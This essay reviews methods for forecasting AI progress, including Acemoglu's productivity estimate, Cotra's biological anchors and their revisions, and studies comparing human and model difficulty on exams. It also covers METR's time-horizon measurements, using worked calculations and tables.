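Economists can make the same mistake with careful figures. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from four numbers:

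1. Language models could affect about 20% of American work tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those cases.
3. Where it happened, it would cut labour costs by about 30%.
4. Labour makes up about half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by 15%.

The share of all work that becomes cheaper is

0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%

If a task costs 15% less, the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.176 times as much of it, a gain of 17.6%. The effect on the whole economy is then

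4.6% × 17.6% = 0.8%

Multiplying 4.6% by the 15% saving directly gives 0.7%, the figure Acemoglu published, and the small difference is unimportant. The 23% is a more serious problem because it comes from a study of computer vision, which may have quite different costs from a language model.

Erdil accepts the answer as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models. His objection is to the first number, which describes what AI could do around 2023 but has to hold for ten years. Suppose that new abilities raised the exposed share to 60%, and that falling prices made automation worthwhile in 80% of those cases. With the same saving on each task, the gain would be

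0.60 × 0.80 × 17.6% = 8.4%

That is more than ten times the original estimate. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how much the forecast depends on a fixed list of tasks.

Acemoglu could still prove roughly right, because companies may take a long time to use what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when people use it widely and when it changes the economy. The gaps can last decades, as they did with electricity. Slow productivity growth at first would therefore be poor evidence that the list of tasks had stayed fixed.

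### Trends for some tasks, people for others

Erdil proposes that forecasters use trends for tasks that AI can already do with some competence, and a comparison with people for tasks it can't do at all or does very badly. For the second kind of task, he relies on his four conditions for matching the brain.

Epoch's formula shows why trends fail on tasks that AI can't yet do. Take a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and models that improve by 14 points a year:

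| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −34 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −20 | 1.5% |
| 3 | −6 | 22% |
| 4 | +8 | 84% |

At the end of year 2, someone who drew a straight line through the scores would expect AI to need about 35 more years to reach 50%, but it gets there in less than two. A forecaster who knew the benchmark's difficulty could avoid this mistake. But while every model scores close to zero, the data show only that the difficulty is high, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the comparison with people.

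Robotics gives an early test. In March 2025, Erdil named it as an area where good benchmarks didn't exist and every system would do very poorly. By November 2026, a public benchmark called RoboDojo had models control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says the model also got much better at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

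The jump supports Erdil's warning against extrapolating linearly from low scores, but it gives less support to the comparison with people. His evolutionary argument correctly placed robotics after mathematics, but it gave no reason to expect a general model to improve so much between versions. Controlling a simulated robot is still very different from doing a plumber's job, so the order he predicted for manual jobs may still hold.

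The comparison can also mislead because it gives a level of resources that should be enough, but not how soon developers will find a good enough algorithm. It also doesn't cover tasks that people can't do. No brain had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so there was no existence proof that one could. AI's rapid improvement on easier mathematics gave forecasters better evidence.

It can also be hard to tell which side of Erdil's line a task is on. AI seems able to do some office work, which would make trends a suitable way to forecast it. But even the models at the top of Epoch's index failed Hong's tests of office work, so the trend in test scores may not carry over. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability) with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At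 80% reliability, the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they measure the work that forecasters care about. Naam wants forecasters to extrapolate from that record instead of from benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

### How the other methods compare

In their review, Sarma and colleagues place both of Erdil's methods in a wider group. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.

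| Method | Central estimate for AGI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2047 | Answers depend heavily on the wording |
| Forecasting platforms | About 2033 | They need a narrow definition that someone can check |
| Models based on computing power, often the brain's | Around 2030 with updated trends | Small changes in uncertain inputs move the date by decades |
| Extending measured trends | No single date | It "cannot predict discontinuities" |

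The dates are not directly comparable because each method defines AGI differently. Wording alone can shift the date by decades. In the 2023 survey behind the first row, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Surveys and forecasting platforms don't avoid the problem of breaks, because the people who answer have to form their views somehow. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved the following year. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033.

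Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are not fully independent. Researchers who answer surveys and forecasters on Metaculus see the same new models and read the same charts of AI progress, and the updated computing models use some of the same trends. If those trends are misleading, all four methods could be wrong in the same direction.

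## Have forecasts based on the brain's computing power got the dates right?

Forecasters have used the brain's computing power to predict when AI will reach human level since at least the 1980s, so some of the predicted dates have passed. These forecasts predict both when computers will reach a certain speed and when machines will match people, and the two predictions need to be judged separately.

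### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would offer this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both projections held up. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, supercomputers reached the level he projected for 2010 in 2008. The PlayStation 5, a games console that went on sale for $499 in 2020, performs about 10^13 operations a second.

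Critics also attribute a much worse prediction to him. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a group that forecasts AI progress, says Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Alexander and Yudkowsky also give 2010. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, several readers dispute this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the 2010 date came from misreading the sentence about supercomputers, and that Moravec expected AI to transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. The writer Gwern said Moravec treated cheap computing power as something researchers need before they can properly start. Kokotajlo went back to the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, which means by 2038. The supposed 1999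 revision is also doubtful, because Moravec had already given 2040 in *The Universal Robot* (1991).

Old AI forecasts often look less foolish in context. Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many of them. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon is famous for writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough, unpredictable surroundings.

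If Moravec meant 2010, he was wrong, and if he meant 2030 or 2038, it is too early to say. On any reading, a computer of the right speed was not enough by itself, because somebody also has to train the system that runs on it. A 10-teraops machine running for a year performs

10^13 operations per second × 3 × 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^20 operations

That is about 1,000 times less than the training of GPT-3, which usually failed to add four-digit numbers.

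Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^16 operations a second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will match people in conversation in 2029. *Biological Anchors* gives his date as 2023, but in a 2001 essay that was the year when he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a brain has. This hardware forecast failed, because in 2023 an H100 chip performed about 10^15 FLOP per second and cost around $30,000. His forecast for AI has three years left and could still come true, but the prices he projected would have little to do with it.

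### Cotra's forecast and her revisions

Cotra's biological anchors model gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052. Nothing that happened before the end of 2026 could refute those numbers. But in 2022 Cotra herself brought her median forward to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030.

By 2026 she was forecasting from AI's own past performance. In January she predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 that year, and it had reached 174 by November. She also gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she admitted that her software forecast was already too low. She had guessed that by December the best model would complete half of the tasks that take a programmer 24 hours. A model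 released in February could already complete half of the tasks that take about 12 hours, so she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

Other forecasters have kept Cotra's method of projecting effective compute but no longer base the compute requirement on the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project originally based its requirement on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland brought forward their median dates for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

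Cotra was much better than most at predicting how much developers would spend. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares her with forecasters in a 2022 tournament. A typical participant expected the largest run to cost about $100 million in 2030, and even the boldest expected only about $250 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of two or three, but the participants' forecasts for 2030 were already too low by 2025.

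### The error in the growth rates

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the late date mainly to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would raise efficiency only 1.3-fold a year. Efficiency has instead grown 3.0-fold a year, while the computation available to developers has grown 3.6-fold. Together, these increases have raised effective compute about 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra based that number on a study of six image classifiers. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on a task nobody has yet managed. This adjustment was sensible, but it made her error worse. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy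 ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

It is less clear what total growth Cotra assumed. Alexander says 3.6-fold a year, but this may be a mistake, since his essay gives the same number for the measured growth in computation alone. Cotra's long-run trends multiply to about 2.4-fold a year. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, puts the assumption in a later version of the model at about 2.5-fold.

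As an illustration, suppose that human-level AI needs twelve orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more effective compute than developers used in 2020. Then

years needed = 12 ÷ log10(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years | Arrival if counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Crox's figure for the assumption | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for the assumption | 22 | 2042 |
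| 10.7-fold | Measured growth | 12 | 2032 |

The 3.6-fold row also shows what would have happened if computation had grown as measured but algorithms had not improved. None of these dates is a forecast, because growth may not continue at the same rate. Crox expects money to become a constraint around 2030, when data centres for the next generation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The model had looked robust when people changed its inputs. In 2022, Alexander changed several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had made algorithms improve faster while making chips get cheaper more slowly, so his changes partly cancelled out. The model's real errors mostly pushed the forecast in the same direction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for very uncertain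 growth rates.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust that rate because only one suitable study of it existed. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision made about five changes that moved the date earlier, and none simply raised that rate. So she did have room to adjust the forecast in other ways, though this doesn't show that she did so to reach an acceptable answer.

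### Davidson's revision and its report card

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's other main prediction, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

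Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements two years later. Alexander writes that the updated numbers bring the date to 2030, which suggests that growth rates explain nearly everything. Crox's results say otherwise:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
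| Both | Late 2028 |

Lowering the compute requirement made more difference than changing the growth rates. Crox cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000, and didn't base the new figure on the brain. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He calls this change more debatable than the one to growth rates, and it is, because nobody has measured what percentage of research an AI can do. His forecast of about 2030 is an average over several scenarios. In the most aggressive one, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which now looks wrong.

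### Why the correction doesn't vindicate the brain

The largest measured error in Cotra's forecast therefore concerns budgets, chips and algorithms, which have nothing to do with the brain. So neither the failure of the 2052 date nor the more plausible date that comes from correcting the growth rates is evidence about whether the brain is a good guide.

The reason is that a date depends on two unknowns. If developers started at about 10^23 FLOP in 2020,

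date = 2020 + log10(requirement ÷ 10^23) ÷ log10(growth per year)

Growth of 2.5-fold a year gives a forecast of 2032 if the requirement is about 10^28 FLOP, as does growth of 10.7-fold a year if the requirement is about 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo, commenting on the comparison with the tournament, said that he could replace only Cotra's requirement with one he found reasonable and get a median of about 2030. Measurements have since established that growth was fast, but not whether the requirement was right. The requirement could still be far too high, in which case human-level AI would arrive even sooner than the corrected model implies.

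Alexander defends the requirement on the grounds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that practises on tasks lasting hours or days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* compares this to a chief economist's growth forecast that gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled, the prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The essay considers the evolution anchor similarly absurd, since most of the computation it counts comes from nematodes. The comparison is exaggerated, as the essay admits, and Alexander is right that the nematodes did not cause the late date. Still, agreement between the middle anchor and the average shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

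### Yudkowsky's faster route

Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050 but refused to give a probability for each year, because he feared that putting numbers on his intuitions would make them worse. He reasoned that if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a faster method first, so AI should arrive earlier whether or not deep learning progressed quickly. Alexander thinks deep learning did progress quickly, so he gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting an earlier date, even though no new paradigm has appeared.

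*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit than Alexander does, because it counts having models reason before answering as the faster route to AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only two or three times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting the model work longer on each question. Alexander considers this change too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the essay adds that it gave developers about two years of progress at little expense, but that running a model for ever longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Even so, Cotra's forecast left out this gain, which made AI arrive sooner, as Yudkowsky's argument implied.

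Yudkowsky's argument was weaker as a forecast than as a criticism. New methods can also need more computation than old ones, as deep learning did, and Moravec is usually thought to have expected AI too soon. Yudkowsky answered that the right amount of training lies somewhere between all of evolution and one childhood, and that better methods would move it towards childhood. This answer is itself a comparison with biology. His forecast of "well before 2050" also covers so many years that he could be right for reasons he didn't foresee.

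He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always say AI is about thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away when she wrote. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that this match did little to undermine her report. Forecasts since then have broken the rule, and most now give dates much earlier than 2056, which is thirty years away.

### What would test the requirement

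The formula above gives a rough timetable for each of Cotra's anchors:

| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 2.5-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2065 | 2037 |

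At the measured rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 and had reached roughly 10^30 FLOP of effective compute by the end of 2026. If people agreed now that AI had matched human ability, every anchor except the lifetime one would have been too high, the medium-horizon one by a factor of about 30,000. If effective compute passed 10^37 FLOP and AI still hadn't matched human ability, all but the evolution anchor would look too low. The short-horizon anchor fails only if developers use around 10^32 FLOP and that isn't enough. Alexander thinks events have already ruled it out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI, but Cotra's horizon is the length of a practice attempt in training, not the length of the tasks AI can do.

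If human-level AI arrived between 2029 and 2034, that would fit the brain-based requirement. But it would be weak support for it, because forecasting platforms give the same years without relying on the brain.

Cotra's requirement of 10^34 FLOP is also hard to test because it assumes the methods of 2020, and nobody will ever use that much computation with those methods. To compare a future system with the requirement, researchers will have to multiply the computation it used by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved since 2020. Three estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) put the improvement at about three- to fourfold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 18 over ten years.

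Such a multiplier may not exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gain from a new method as how much more computation the old method would need to do as well, but some old methods might never do as well, however much computation they used. By Christiano's figures for chess, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power the winner used, but the software of 1995 could not realistically reach the standard of 2015 on any hardware.

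Researchers could test the idea sooner on smaller brains, by checking whether AI matches an animal when it uses as much computation as that animal's brain. Cotra tried a version of this, noting that AlphaStar used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander asked which task this judgment was based on. A fair test would name the animal, the task and the amount of computation before anyone trained the system.

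## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for AI?

A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would match people still wouldn't know which tasks it would master first. The obvious guide is how hard people find each task. Studies of how well this works often mix two questions. The first, which matters most to a forecaster, is whether models fail on the questions that people fail. The second is whether models can judge what people find hard, as a teacher must when setting an exam. The answers can differ, since a mathematics professor who never gets a school question wrong may have little idea which ones pupils get wrong.

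### Failing on the same questions

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 language models on 2,000 difficult mathematics questions. Each question had a difficulty rating on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, which prepares pupils for mathematics competitions. The models' average accuracy at each rating tended to fall as the rating rose, with a rank correlation of −0.52.

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The figure is negative here only because a high rating means a hard question and high accuracy means an easy one. If both numbers measured difficulty, it would be +0.52. An invented example with five levels of difficulty comes out close to that:

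| Level | Order for people (1 = easiest) | Order for models | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so with n = 5 levels

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × 10 ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5

Levels D and E are the hardest for both people and the models in this example, but the rest of the order differs. In six of the ten possible pairs of levels, the same level is harder for both.

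The −0.52 describes averages for whole levels. For individual questions, the correlation was only about 0.34. If two questions with different ratings were chosen at random, the one with the higher rating would be harder for the models a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The true link may be stronger than this, because all the questions were fairly hard, and questions of similar difficulty are hard to rank. The ratings are also a questionable measure of human difficulty. They reflect how much reasoning a question seems to need, not how many pupils got it wrong, and language models may have assigned some of them.

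In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem by using difficulty figures from real students. They gave 21 models questions from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two halves of the SAT, the American college entrance test. They estimated how hard each question was for the models based on which ones got it right. The middle columns below give the share of questions that more than 90% of the models answered correctly. Figures for the easier two-thirds are calculated from the study's figures for the hardest third and for the whole exam.

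| Exam | Rank correlation with students | Nearly all models right, hardest third | Nearly all models right, easier two-thirds | Easy for students, but most models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 78% | 0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22% | 42% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 56% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 66% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, the models did almost as well on questions students found hard as on questions students found easy. Medical students struggle partly because they have to remember so much, which isn't a problem for a model trained on the textbooks. In SAT mathematics, the models did much worse on the questions students found hard, probably because extra steps give both people and models more chances to make mistakes. The correlations between human and model difficulty are low partly because so many questions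 were easy for every model, which leaves few differences in difficulty to compare.

The last column is relevant to Moravec's paradox, which in its popular version holds that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and that tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI. Many questions that students found hard were easy for the models, but almost no questions that students found easy were hard for the models. Written exams therefore support only the first half of the paradox. Evidence for the second half has to come from tasks such as reading a clock.

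*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions people consider easy were generally easier for models too. But even larger, more heavily trained models had no level of difficulty below which they stopped making mistakes. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail to add 3913 and 92. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described the result as a mismatch with what people expect, in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The team later collected dozens of similar mistakes by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

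The figures from Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem has shrunk, though they don't replicate the 2024 study. The figures include only questions that most models got wrong, so they leave out errors made by a single model. Li, Xu and colleagues found that models still got easy questions wrong. When they reworded questions that models usually answer correctly, without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from 80% to 69%. However, they had trained the rewriting program to produce questions that models fail, so ordinary rewording would probably reduce accuracy less.

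### Judging what people find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues also showed the models the correct answer to each question and asked them to rate its difficulty for students. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to the students' results, especially among the stronger models. The models therefore largely shared their mistakes about difficulty, and averaging over many models can't remove shared mistakes.

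The four correlations based on the models' own errors average 0.28, the same as those based on their ratings. These figures don't really support the researchers' conclusion that the models' errors match the students' difficulties even less well than their ratings do. Errors do worse only when compared with the ratings from the better models.

The models were hardly better at judging which questions were hard for them. A model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had answered correctly only 56% of the time. The models also could not convincingly play a weak student. Telling them to do so usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

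More capable models can be worse at judging the difficulty of questions. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked several GPT models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labelled 92% of the medium questions easy and recognised fewer than 5% of the hard ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, correctly labelled 85% of the medium questions and 43% of the hard ones. GPT-5.4's labels still had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true levels, so they partly followed the correct order, but nearly all were too low. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found that models also underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

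Models do much better when researchers describe the students in detail. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated classrooms with pupils at the four achievement levels of an American national assessment. The simulated results correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with the real difficulty of the mathematics questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions that 536 pupils had taken. The researchers told each simulated pupil which of five skills it had, such as borrowing from a whole number. In the best case, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rank correlation with the real pupils rose from 0.24 to 0.86, even though the researchers assigned the skills at random.

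This is a small test, and experts had already identified the five skills, which was much of the work. Still, it suggests that models have more information about human difficulty than their direct ratings show. That is useful to people who write exams. For forecasters, it is a reason not to rely on a model's guesses about how hard tasks are, but it doesn't otherwise help them predict what AI will fail at.

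### METR's time horizon

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, whereas exam boards measure a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A review on the blog emptysqua.re explains that each task's time is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

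METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that Epoch's index uses for test scores:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × ln(horizon ÷ task time)))

The horizon takes the place of capability and the task time that of difficulty, so the chance is 50% when the two are equal. The constant k is the slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on the curve for that model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes. These imply that k is about 0.58, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve:

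| Time for a skilled person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

Even with a horizon of nearly five hours, the model would therefore fail at more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour. The five hours refer to how long a person takes, not how long the model takes.

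The 50% horizon grew greatly from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 16 hours |

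METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. By early 2026, it was growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

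### How well human time fits

METR's method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a curve whose slope could vary. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumes every doubling is equally hard will misjudge how hard the next one is.

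Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. Suppose that long tasks were hard only because they gave the model more chances to make a fatal mistake, at a constant rate per minute of human work. Success would then halve with every further horizon's worth of work:

chance of success = 0.5^(task time ÷ horizon)

The 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 27 minutes. The real success curve is much flatter, so the model must fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones for reasons not captured by how long the tasks take people.

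The human times are uncertain too. A pseudonymous analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for this in several ways. METR's average leaves out people who failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer. Including their attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double. The trend would change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

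### What the tasks leave out

The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure because the models can do nearly all of the tasks. To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. METR (2026) acknowledged that even an updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, so the model's apparent doubling of the previous record within two months could be partly noise. METR also called its measurements at the level of Claude Mythos Preview noisy, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

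In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, raises two other objections. He argues that 50% success is a low bar, since the main problem with these models is that people can't rely on them. He also points out that the horizon covers software tasks, so it doesn't show that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly, which any adult can do in a little over two hours.

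The second objection matters more for forecasting. Developers can track the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one, and the two follow similar trends, but they can't use a software horizon at any level of reliability to work out the horizon for watching films. METR's original tasks were also well defined and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is, or deal with colleagues who disagree about whether it went well.

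### Good within a field, poor between fields

Human difficulty can predict AI's difficulty well within a field and badly across fields. An invented example shows how. Suppose an AI attempts three tasks with pictures and three in software:

| Task | Time for a skilled person | AI success |
|---|---|---|
| Picture task 1 | 1 minute | 50% |
| Picture task 2 | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Picture task 3 | 20 minutes | 10% |
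| Software task 1 | 30 minutes | 95% |
| Software task 2 | 2 hours | 80% |
| Software task 3 | 8 hours | 60% |

Within each field, the order of difficulty is exactly the same for people and AI, a rank correlation of 1. Across all six tasks, the correlation is −0.54. Someone who pooled them would conclude that tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI, although that is false in both fields.

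METR's formula explains the difference. It uses the time a task takes people and the AI's time horizon, which can differ between fields. The horizon depends on things such as how much training data exists and whether a program can score practice attempts. These are roughly the same for every task within a field, so the tasks differ mostly in how many steps they have and how much there is to keep track of, both of which make a task harder for people and AI.

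The real gap between fields can be enormous. The best model in September 2026 read about two-thirds of clock faces correctly. If a person needs ten seconds to read a clock, and the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer in the same way it did for Claude Opus 4.5, that implies a horizon of about half a minute. By then, the horizon for software was at least 16 hours, well over a thousand times longer. The comparison is rough because it combines results from different models, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

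Within a field, difficulty for people can predict the order in which AI gains abilities, as it did in mathematics. Models managed simple sums first, then high-school exams such as the AIME (GPT-5 solved 93% of the 2024 problems when Li, Xu and colleagues tested it), then Olympiad problems and finally the Riemann hypothesis. Human difficulty did not predict the dates, however. Someone judging by human careers would not have expected models to get from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year.

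### Scoring the predicted order

Erdil published his predicted order of automation in December 2024, so there are now two years of events for testing both his prediction and Karpathy and Wei's rival view that AI masters checkable tasks first.

| Work | Erdil | Karpathy and Wei | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early | Early | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Software | Early | Early | Half of tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours |
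| Designing research and judging arguments | Early, if the data exists | Late | Behind people |
| Repetitive robot work | Late | Early if simulation is good enough | In use in a car factory |
| Plumbing and surgery | Late | Late | Simple handling tasks, not the jobs |

Mathematics is a clear success for both accounts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence than a high exam score because the answer could not have been in the training data. The proof counts against AI as Normal Technology, where Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. But it fits his distinction between closed fields, which have complete rules, and open ones, because formal mathematics is about as closed as a field can be.

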